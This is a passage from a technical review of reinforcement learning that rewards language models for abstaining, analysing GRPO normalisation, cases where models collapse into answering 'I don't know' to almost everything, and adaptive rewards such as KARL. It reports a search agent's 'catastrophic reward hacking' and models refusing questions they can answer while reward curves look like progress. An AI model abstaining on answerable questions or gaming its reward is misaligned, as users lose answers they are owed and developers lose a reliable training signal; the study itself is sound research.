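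A group directly affects abstention only if it contains both abstentions and answers. If all eight responses are of the same kind, every advantage is zero. Among the groups that do affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Abstaining always has the higher reward in such a group, so GRPO makes it more likely.

These groups are common on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is otherwise wrong. About 39% of its groups of eight responses will contain both wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and 18% will contain at least one abstention and at least one correct answer. The model never abstains on an easy question that it always gets right, so training has no abstentions to discourage there.

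Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained models with the same ternary reward in *TruthRL*, and they divide the groups in a similar way. They call a group "pro-abstention" if it has only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" if it has an abstention and at least one correct answer. The second name is misleading because some of these groups also encourage abstention. Under the ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the wrong answers in its group outnumber the correct ones. In the earlier example of two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage was +0.44.

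A model that is right one time in 20 should abstain under the ternary reward, and training on these groups teaches it to. This becomes harmful when the model also starts abstaining on questions that it can answer, or could soon learn to answer. Abstention probably spreads easily because thousands of hard questions all reinforce the same short response, while each correct answer is useful for only a few questions.

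Gao and colleagues' counts don't show this spread directly, and they count every group equally, whether its advantage is large or small. Their remedy provides stronger support, because it cancels the effect of these groups on half the data early in training and avoids the early collapse.

### Why a tiny reward has a full-sized effect

Making the reward for abstaining very small does little to limit the problem under GRPO, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation.

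In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the ternary reward gives the abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the abstention's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If a wrong answer instead earns 0 and an abstention 0.05, the mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.0165. The abstention's advantage is then 0.04375/0.0165, which is again +2.65, and each wrong answer's is again −0.38. The gap between the two rewards is 20 times smaller, but this shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the advantages don't change.

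Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the general formula for groups with only two reward values, which they use to study correct and wrong answers. Applied to *k* abstentions and *G* − *k* wrong answers, it becomes

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The formula contains only the counts, not the rewards. Wang and colleagues object that a lucky guess in a group of failures gets the same large advantage as a properly reasoned answer. A rare abstention among wrong answers also gets a large advantage in this way.

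The size of the abstention reward does matter once a group also contains a correct answer, but normalisation still distorts its effect. Consider groups of 16 with one abstention, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.05 and a wrong answer 0. If all 15 attempts fail, the abstention's advantage is +3.87. If one attempt succeeds, the rewards vary much more, and the abstention's advantage is only −0.06. It therefore takes many groups with one success to offset a single group in which every attempt fails. Averaged over the possible results, the abstention's advantage stays positive until an attempt has about a 16% chance of success, although attempting has the higher expected reward once that chance exceeds 5%.

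This break-even point rises as the model abstains more often, so the model needs a higher chance of being right before training encourages it to answer. Suppose that 15 of the 16 responses are abstentions. The remaining attempt has an advantage of +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong. For any abstention reward between 0 and 1, training therefore discourages answering, on average, unless the model is right at least half the time.

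These break-even points follow from the GRPO formula for a single question and are not published findings. They leave out the KL anchor and any influence from other questions.

### A search agent paid 0.05 to abstain

Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment on their search agent. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and a fixed amount for abstaining, which differed between runs. With these rewards, the abstention threshold equals the fixed amount, so an agent rewarded 0.05 for abstaining should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. All results are percentages averaged over three tests.

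| Start | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| No cold start | 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| No cold start | 0.10 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| No cold start | 0.20 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Cold start | 0.20 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Cold start | 0.40 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Cold start | 0.60 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
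| Cold start | 0.80 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 74.7 |

Without a cold start, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.05 turned an agent that almost always answered into one that almost always abstained. The formula above explains why the change was so abrupt. When the reward is 0, wrong answers and abstentions are rewarded equally, so the agent learns nothing from a group made up of only those two, but with any reward above 0 the same group has a full-sized effect on training.

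Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic reward hacking. The term usually means that a model has found an unintended way to earn a high reward, but this agent ended with a low one. By abstaining on nearly everything, it would average about 0.05 per question, compared with 0.49 for the run that gave no reward for abstention. Training led the agent away from the better policy, so its incentives alone don't explain the collapse.

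Early training is especially risky for this agent because, until it learns to search, many of its groups will contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The model could sometimes answer the training questions, though, because Zhang and colleagues had used a trial run to remove those it always or never answered correctly.

Other parts of the setup make the cause less certain. Training rewarded good citations more heavily than the answer, and it is unclear how this affected abstentions. The outcome rewards were normalised separately, so the cancellation still applied to them. The setup also had no KL anchor. A separate mechanism kept the agent's choice of words varied but did not prevent the collapse.

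After a cold start, the agent did not collapse at any abstention reward from 0.2 to 0.8. It could already answer more than half of the test questions, so a much larger share of its groups would have included a correct answer. Its abstentions were also selective. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.2 reduced wrong answers by 16.3 points and correct answers by 6.4 points.

The size of the reward still had a limited effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention by 22.7 percentage points, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 added only 20.2, although the second change should move the abstention threshold from 20% to 80%. Normalisation would produce this pattern. So would a set of questions on which the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because few questions would have success rates between the two thresholds.

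In these runs, the cold-started agent learned to abstain when every question offered a reward for abstaining, so it must have produced some abstentions during training. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that the agent barely abstained after training on mixes with up to 30% unanswerable questions because it never produced an abstention to reward.

### The same ternary reward, a failure and a success

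Gao and colleagues reported excessive abstention with the standard ternary reward, while Wei and colleagues reported success with the same reward and the same two models. Both groups tested on NaturalQuestions without retrieved documents. The table compares their results in percentages. The abstention rates for Wei and colleagues and the last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

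| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after | Abstained after | Wrong after | Correct minus wrong, before | Correct minus wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama | 38.7 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | −16.6 | 23.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen | 23.0 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | −21.5 | 6.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama | 43.9 | 43.8 | 25.3 | 30.9 | −5.3 | 12.9 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen | 27.7 | 23.5 | 51.5 | 25.0 | −32.4 | −1.5 |

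Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Wei and colleagues judge a model mainly by a truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is also what the ternary reward trains models to maximize. By that score, the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment did better than those in Wei and colleagues' own. Qwen's correct answers fell by almost half, but its wrong answers fell by nearly nine tenths, so its precision rose from 34% to 70%. It was far too cautious for a user who wants answers, but it could still distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

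The comparison is not exact, because Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions while Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, another set of factual questions. The models in the first experiment were therefore trained on the same kind of question as the test. Their abstaining carried over to other subjects to varying degrees. After training, Qwen abstained on 67.8% of the biomedical questions in BioASQ, up from 21.8%, but on only 8.2% of the questions in ARC-Challenge.

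Wei and colleagues had their clearest success on CRAG when the model also received retrieved web pages. With the ternary reward, Llama's correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and it abstained on the remaining 24.0%. A version trained with a binary reward, +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, reached 60.3% correct but was wrong on 39.5%. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward halved the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points.

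Two further results suggest that this model had learned to tell questions it could answer from those it couldn't. It abstained 84.5% of the time on difficult CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. On the maths problems in GSM8K, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. A model trained by R-Tuning solved 2.4% of the same problems and abstained on 91.3%. Both models had trained on CRAG and not on maths.

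Retrieval may explain much of the difference between the two groups' results. With web pages to read, Llama began with slightly more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering everything would earn more than abstaining on everything. On NaturalQuestions without documents, wrong answers exceeded correct ones by 16.6 points, so abstaining on everything would earn more. Qwen without retrieval began with a similar excess of wrong answers on CRAG, and its results there look more like those of Gao and colleagues. Its abstention rose to 66.4%, and its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

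*TruthRL* also reports a collapse that occurred when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based checker. The trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG and got almost nothing right. A rule-based checker can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Suppose a model always attempts an answer and is right 60% of the time. Its average ternary reward is +0.20 with an accurate grader, but −0.28 if the grader rejects 40% of its correct answers. The reward then favors abstaining, even on questions the model can answer.

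Gao and colleagues found that using the flexible grader, a language model, to identify abstentions as well as check answers led training to encourage ambiguous responses that could pass as either an answer or an admission of ignorance. They therefore identified abstentions by their wording and used the language model only to check the remaining answers.

### Complete collapse at a small batch size

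The 83.0% in the table is severe overcaution but not complete collapse. Gao and colleagues saw complete collapse when they varied the batch size, the number of questions that contribute to each update of the model. With the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, though less sharply at the larger two. At 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning, because every response in every group then earned the same reward.

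A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the best change to the model, so a few batches that happen to contain many hard questions could push the model into abstaining. Smaller batches also mean more updates, which give the model more opportunities to move away from where it started. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions, which makes 300 updates at a batch size of 64 and 75 at 256, and used the same learning rate for both. The speed of the collapse suggests that the number of updates is not the whole explanation.

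A small batch isn't sufficient for collapse, though. Wei and colleagues trained with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate and KL coefficient (0.001) as Gao and colleagues, and most of their runs did not collapse. They used a different dataset and let the model reason step by step for up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues limited it to a direct answer of at most 64 tokens. Reasoning before answering may give a model better evidence about whether it knows the answer, but neither group tested this. A small batch isn't necessary for collapse either, since Zhang and colleagues' search agent collapsed at a batch size of 256. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* derives collapse from the reward itself and treats successes such as *TruthRL* as compatible with its theory.

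### Raising the reward step by step

If collapse depends on whether abstaining earns more on average than answering, a stronger model should collapse only at a higher abstention reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, which contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, while the reward for abstaining varied. The thresholds in the table are calculated from these rewards.

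| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen3: correct | Qwen3: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 41.0 |

An ideal learner would also never abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns −0.5 on average, the same as abstaining, so a model with any relevant knowledge should answer.

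The models' original accuracy explains most of the rest. Without the fifth option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so always answering would earn it an average reward of −0.06. That is more than it would get for abstaining when the abstention reward is −0.5 or −0.25, but less when it is 0 or 0.3, the two settings in which Granite abstained heavily. Qwen3 answered 67.5% correctly and would average +0.35 by always answering, slightly more than the largest abstention reward. It never collapsed, although it became much more cautious.

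An ideal learner would do better than either extreme by still answering the questions it is surest of. Granite presumably had more than a 65% chance of answering some questions correctly, yet at a reward of 0.3 it answered none. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

*TIAR* (2026) objects to the fixed reward itself, arguing that the ternary reward sets the threshold at one half whatever the difficulty of the questions, and so treats them all as equally difficult. The threshold is fixed at one half, but that doesn't treat all questions as equally difficult, because a model that can judge its chances of being right will answer easy questions and abstain on hard ones. The difficulty of the training set matters when the model can't yet make that judgement.

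The starting model can matter more than the reward. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on MATH, a set of harder problems without answer options. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the trained model solved 66.0% of the problems and never abstained. It had abstained on only 0.03% before training, so the reward rarely applied. When they used R-Tuning before reinforcement learning with the same reward, the model abstained on 81.2% of the problems and solved 8.6%.

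Jha and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" targets dominated the supervised stage and that reinforcement learning could not reverse the effect. This explanation fits the results on MATH but not those on MedMCQA. On MedMCQA after R-Tuning, Granite abstained on only 4% to 8% of the questions at every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1, and it answered 46% to 48% correctly. The version without supervised training abstained on 78% at a reward of 0.

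The MATH results also show that normalisation cannot fully explain the collapse. After R-Tuning, abstention rose gradually with the reward, from 5.4% at −0.95 to 26.0% at −0.6, 44.4% at −0.5 and 96.1% at 0. A reward of −0.9 is equivalent to the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent for abstaining. Adding 1 to all three rewards and halving them turns one set into the other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. Yet the search agent abstained on 99.9% of its questions, while Granite abstained on only 6.6%. Granite was solving about a quarter of the problems, enough for many of its groups to contain a correct answer. An agent that had yet to learn to search would have had far fewer such groups.

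## Why a collapsed model does not recover

In several of the runs described so far, including those of Zhang and colleagues' search agent, further training did not bring a collapsed model's answers back, even though a model that abstains on everything could earn more reward by answering the questions it knows. The fullest explanation is in an August 2026 preprint by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They study gradient training, rather than an ideal learner, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Two forces might pull a collapsed model back: the reward for answering easy questions and the KL anchor to the starting model. Their central result is that both fade at the same rate as the model stops answering.

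### Both forces fade together

Suppose that a model faced with a question first decides whether to answer at all, and answers with probability

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Here *v* is the log-odds of answering. It is 0 when the model answers half the time, about −4.6 when it answers one time in 100, and about −9.2 when it answers one time in 10,000. Training moves *v* up or down.

If the model would be right with probability *q*, answering earns *m*(*q*) = *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive above the threshold that Chow's rule sets. The expected reward for the question is therefore σ(*v*)*m*(*q*). Subtracting the KL penalty and differentiating with respect to *v* gives the total push on the decision:

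$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m(q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

where *v*₀ is the starting model's log-odds and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward. The second is the pull of the anchor, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point, much as a spring would. But the factor σ′(*v*) multiplies both, and it shrinks towards zero as the model approaches total abstention.

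The table shows this calculation for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.001 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time. Both forces push the model towards answering.

| Probability of answering | σ′(*v*) | Push from the reward | Pull of the KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.000065 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.0000011 |

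From the first row to the last, the push from the reward falls by a factor of 2,500. The anchor's pull falls by a factor of more than 400, even though the model is over five times as far from its starting point.

A model that answers one time in 10,000 almost never receives the reward for a correct answer, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The anchor to the starting model also weakens, because the KL divergence is an average over the current model's responses. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, answers contribute almost nothing to that average, however common they were at the start.

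The KL penalty for always abstaining is limited. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence from it of −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, this lowers the reward by 0.002. Using accuracy figures from a public leaderboard, Che and colleagues calculate that β must exceed 0.116 for a starting model that answers 88% of questions to score better than one that always abstains. For a starting model that answers 99.9%, the threshold is 0.041. β is usually between 0.001 and 0.05, which is below the first threshold and mostly below the second.

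If the anchor's divergence ran the other way, averaging over the starting model's responses, the penalty would grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approached zero, and the answer rate would stay at a level roughly proportional to β. Standard training doesn't use that direction. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied responses to keep a model exploring, but its effect fades near total abstention, as the usual anchor's does.

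The usual anchor can even push the model towards abstaining. It penalises changes in the content of answers only when the model answers, so if training has changed the answers more than the refusals, abstaining reduces the penalty. This effect was negligible in the simulations.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

A small gradient makes learning slow but doesn't reverse it. In every row of the table, training still pushes the model towards answering. If each question had its own value of *v*, with no connection to the others, the model would eventually make the right decision almost everywhere. The two forces balance at

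$$v^* = v_0 + \frac{m(q)}{\beta}$$

With the values above, *v*\* is about 452 for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and about −3,400 for one it gets right 20% of the time. The model would answer the first and decline the second. When Che and colleagues simulated separate decisions, the model's choices matched Chow's rule at every confidence level they tested, and it answered 25.9% of the questions, exactly the ideal share.

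In their analysis, collapse therefore requires three conditions besides the vanishing factor. First, answering every question must lose reward on average, which happens when average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ). Second, the questions must share one internal readout of confidence whose values are bounded. Third, the model itself must choose whether to abstain during training, because a model that has to answer every question cannot learn to always abstain.

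The shared readout is what connects hard questions to easy ones. In the analysis, the log-odds of answering take the form

$$v = c_0 + c_1\,\phi$$

where φ is the readout, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from question to question, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the same for all questions. A wrong answer to a hard question lowers *c*₀, and this makes the model less likely to answer everything else.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model gets them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy, and it gets them right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Weighted by their share of the training set, the hard questions push *c*₀ down by 2.5 and the easy ones push it up by 0.145. The downward push is 17 times as strong, so *c*₀ falls and the model comes to abstain on the easy questions too.

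Training could still get the model to answer easy questions again by making *c*₁ larger, which would separate them from the hard ones. But φ can vary by at most 1, so the log-odds for any two questions can differ by at most the size of *c*₁. If *c*₀ has dropped far below zero, *c*₁ has to become very large before the model is likely to answer any question, and *c*₁ grows only with the logarithm of training time. In the main simulation, each increase of one in its size took about eight times as much training as the model had already received.

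How long the collapse lasts depends on the readout. A simulated model with an unbounded readout recovered completely after about 10,000 units of training time. With a bounded readout that carried little information about which questions the model knew, a simulated model was still abstaining on every question after 10 million units. Even this collapsed state is not strictly permanent, but a real training run would end long before the model left it.

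The simulations also show the effect of the first condition. Accuracy was 90% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, for an average of 55%. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, and the model learned to answer selectively. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, and the model ended up answering nothing, whatever the quality of the readout. An ideal learner with the most informative readout would have answered 46.9% of the questions under the same rule.

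Published scores suggest that the condition is easy to meet. AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard of factual questions from 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At its launch, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that at least 33 of them would start to drift towards collapse if trained on such questions with that reward. The inference assumes that each model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off. The drift also depends as much on the questions as on the models, so a developer who chose easier questions would not face the same drift.

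### Why the reward curve looks like progress

Average reward rises throughout a collapse of this kind. Let *D* be the average loss from answering a question, 2.36 in the example with hard and easy questions. When the answer probability *p* is small, it is roughly *e*^*v*, and training lowers *v* at a rate of about *Dp*. Solving that equation gives

$$p \approx \frac{1}{D\,t}, \qquad \text{average reward} = -D\,p \approx -\frac{1}{t}$$

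where *t* is training time. The loss *D* cancels out of the second expression. A harsher penalty makes the model stop answering sooner, but the reward follows nearly the same curve.

This short derivation ignores changes in *c*₁. The full theorem accounts for them and shows that, for most of the collapse, the average reward lies between two curves, one proportional to −1/*t* and the other to −1/(*t* log² *t*). In the main simulation, the reward was −0.0071 at *t* = 100, −0.0005 at *t* = 1,000 and −0.00005 at *t* = 6,000.

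A reward curve that climbs steeply and then levels off just below zero looks like a successful run to a developer watching the log. Abstaining on everything does earn more than the −2.36 the model would get by answering everything. But answering only the easy questions would earn +0.145, and the collapsed model can no longer reach that reward. Until the average reward rises clearly above zero, a developer can immediately tell a selective model from one that always abstains by looking at coverage, but not by looking at reward alone.

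The simulated model eventually began to leave the plateau. Its few remaining answers became concentrated on questions it knew, and its average reward passed zero at about *t* = 11,500. Making the anchor ten times weaker changed that time by only 3.2%. Even then, a system that always took the more likely of the two actions would have kept abstaining on every question until between *t* = 30,000 and *t* = 50,000.

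### What GRPO does to the penalty

The analysis so far uses the reward directly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, which changes the rule the model learns once answers become rare.

The cause is the same cancellation that gave a tiny abstention reward as much effect as a large one. When a group of *G* responses contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1) if it is correct and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, whether λ is 4.5 or 9. The size of the penalty cancels out, so training proceeds as if λ were 1.

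This happens when the answer probability is well below 1/*G*, so that a group seldom contains more than one answer. Training then encourages the model to answer any question it gets right more than half the time, even if the developer chose λ = 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%. Above 1/*G*, most groups contain several answers and the intended threshold applies again.

A question that the model gets right 70% of the time falls between the two thresholds. GRPO makes answers to it more common while they are rare, but once they are common enough, the full penalty makes them rarer again. If the model learned a separate decision for each question, the answer probability would settle near 1/*G*, so the group size would determine how often the model answered. With large groups, the model would attempt such a question only occasionally, and a system that always took the more likely action would never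 attempt it. Che and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for large groups when they say that normalisation creates the hallucinations that the penalty was meant to prevent.

In the earlier example, the smaller effective penalty reduces the imbalance between hard and easy questions from 17:1 to about 2:1, but the net push is still towards abstention. The hard questions now push towards abstaining with a force of 0.40, and the easy ones push towards answering with a force of 0.18, on the same scale.

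When the intended penalty is less than 1, the same distortion makes the rule stricter. The search agent's reward of 0.05 for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.05, which sets the threshold for answering at 5%. But once its answers had become rare, GRPO would have discouraged it from answering any question it had less than a 50% chance of getting right. An agent that has barely learned to search would seldom reach that level. Che and colleagues don't discuss this agent, but their formula offers a good explanation of why it kept abstaining for such a small reward.

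### Why discarding uniform groups does not help

At an answer probability of 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the model learns nothing from them. These groups can be discarded, as in DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. Its dynamic sampling method discards groups with identical rewards and generates new ones until the batch is full. Nie and colleagues consider this a valid way to reduce wasted groups in ordinary maths training.

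It cannot undo an abstention collapse, though. If *g* is the push that a randomly chosen group gives to the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = P(\text{mixed}) \times \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}]$$

where a mixed group is one whose rewards differ. At an answer probability of 0.001, about one group of eight in 125 is mixed. Dynamic sampling fills the batch with these groups and makes each training step about 125 times as strong, but it has to generate about 125 times as many responses to do so. The push per generated response is exactly the same, and so is its direction. If mixed groups were teaching the model to abstain before, they still are.

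Resampling to fill each batch, as DAPO does, makes the collapse faster when measured in training steps. The average reward then approaches zero exponentially instead of as 1/*t*. The KL anchor also becomes weaker relative to the number of responses because it acts once per step, although DAPO removes it. In practice, most implementations limit how many times they try to fill a batch, so a run would probably stall when it reached that limit.

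Nie and colleagues handle uniform groups differently, by replacing the group mean with a fixed reference. Every correct answer then gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, even when the whole group is right or wrong. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the normalised version. But their model was never rewarded for abstaining, and the benefit is unlikely to carry over to a collapsed model. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the gradient on the decision to answer would still contain σ′(*v*).

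### The collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. To meet the first condition, they built a training mix in which the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, so answering was worthwhile only when accuracy was above 82%.

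The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. This let the experimenters read the probability of answering directly from the model's output probabilities instead of estimating it from samples.

They then tracked 500 questions outside the training set that the smaller model could at first reliably answer correctly. At the start, its median probability of answering them was 1.000. After ten training steps it was between 0.004 and 0.008 in the three runs, and after 8,000 steps it was below 0.00002.

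When the experimenters forced the collapsed model to answer, it was still right between 94% and 97% of the time at every check. To test individual questions, they sampled 256 forced answers to each. In each run, accuracy on more than 430 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold throughout, with 95% confidence. Nearly all of the model's abstentions therefore met the definition of false abstention.

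In a control run, the experimenters used the same data and the same random choices but set the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions to zero, keeping only their KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three repetitions. This shows that the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, rather than the easy questions or the KL penalty, caused the model to stop answering questions it knew.

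At the end of training, the gradient from the reward was zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the gradient from the anchor on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the prediction that both would disappear. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108. The rising reward curve appeared in only two of the three runs. The third collapsed before the period for measuring the rise ended.

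The 7B model started from a different position because it was already cautious. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. It still collapsed within ten steps, even though it might have needed little correction, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control, the median rose from 0.555 to 0.930 in the first ten steps and then to 1.000.

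At some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the 7B model began to answer again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it was still declining a sizeable minority of the questions. We can't tell from this single run whether larger models generally escape or why this one did. The smaller model showed no sign of recovery in 8,000 steps. Gao and colleagues' longest runs lasted 300 updates. Steps are not equivalent across experiments with different settings, but a developer who trained for roughly that long would be unlikely to see an escape.

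### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments support some parts of the theory better than others. The runs that trained the whole model used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These runs therefore don't test the effective penalty of one. Che and colleagues tested that in a smaller experiment that trained only four numbers on top of a fixed signal from the 1.5B model. When answers were rare, the push on the decision was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. Quadrupling the group size from 64 to 256 moved the point at which the penalty lost its effect by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

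The planned test of dynamic sampling could not be run because almost every group was uniform from the first step, and the program used up its sampling allowance without filling a batch. The result about dynamic sampling therefore rests on the proof and on exact calculation.

In simulation, they replaced the KL anchor with a penalty on changes to the model's weights. This penalty doesn't contain the vanishing factor. The model then answered 23.4% of the questions with a moderately informative readout and 46.8% with a good one, close to the ideal 25.9% and 46.9%. With a poor readout, it still answered none. They did not try other anchors on a language model.

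The setting was also narrow. Both models belong to one family, and the training mix was extreme, with an average accuracy of about 39% against a threshold of 82%. A manual check of 3,600 graded answers showed that the automatic grader had rejected many correct ones. Correcting for this raises the average to about 46%, still far below the threshold. The proof for full responses assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, but a language model uses the same weights for both. The models also had to choose between answering and refusing with their first symbol. Che and colleagues did not test freely worded refusals, which a model can give after some reasoning.

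### Why TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse

Two methods with the ternary reward, TruthRL and *TIAR*, reduced wrong answers without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. Both methods use a penalty of one, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty has no effect. The methods' training data may also fail to meet the first condition, particularly when the model can read retrieved documents. Where the condition does hold, the theory predicts that reward will rise during a collapse in a run of ordinary length, so a rising reward isn't evidence against a collapse.

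A penalty of one does not prevent collapse by itself, since Gao and colleagues saw complete collapse with the same reward. The outcome depends on whether answering everything loses reward, and for TruthRL with web pages it roughly broke even. After supervised training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer every CRAG question, it got 50.7% correct, just above the one half needed to break even. As reinforcement learning improved its accuracy further, training would soon have favoured answering on average.

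A less prominent experiment by Wei and colleagues is harder to reconcile. They repeated the training with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 rather than one and puts the threshold at 75%. The best accuracy any of their methods reached with this model on CRAG was 60.3%, so answering everything would have earned much less than abstaining on everything, and the first condition held. Yet the model abstained on only 33.7% of the test questions, answered 50.5% correctly and got 15.8% wrong. Its average reward works out at 0.516, slightly more than the 0.5 it would have earned by always abstaining.

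The results without web pages support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with far more wrong answers than correct ones on CRAG, so it too met the first condition if its training also took place without web pages. After training with the ternary reward, its average reward was +0.16. A model on the plateau that the theory describes has an average reward just below zero, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not on the plateau. The run that Wei and colleagues graded with a rule-based checker does fit the theory's description of the plateau, with an average reward of −0.036.

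The TIAR experiments add little on this point. They used 656 training questions, 20 training steps and a single random seed for each setting, so they don't show what would happen in a longer run.

The second condition may explain the successes better than the first. Wei and colleagues found that abstention increased during training in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, but decreased in groups that also contained a correct answer. Decisions on hard and easy questions therefore diverged, which a strongly shared readout would have prevented. Their models could also reason before deciding, which is impossible when a model must choose with its first symbol. Training a model on Che and colleagues' mix and penalty, while letting it reason before it chooses, would test this directly.

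## Rewards that adapt to the question and to the stage of training

A collapsed model rarely recovers, so the reward has to prevent the collapse. A fixed reward makes this difficult because "I don't know" gets the same reward on a question the model nearly always answers correctly as on one it never does. Several recent methods therefore vary the reward for abstaining based on how often the model answers the question correctly, how often it has been abstaining, or how far training has progressed.

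### KARL: abstaining pays only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues designed KARL after their study of collapse under the ternary reward. KARL tests what the model knows using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one response in the group is correct, the question counts as solvable, and a correct answer earns +1 while a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. The label is based on the model at the current step, so it can't become outdated as R-Tuning's labels do.

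In the earlier group of two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention had an advantage of +0.44 under the ternary reward. Under KARL's reward it has −0.58, because the two correct answers mark the question as solvable. But in a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +2.65 under both rewards, since GRPO removes any difference in scale. Gao and colleagues blame these groups for the collapse, and the adaptive reward alone doesn't change the abstention's advantage in them.

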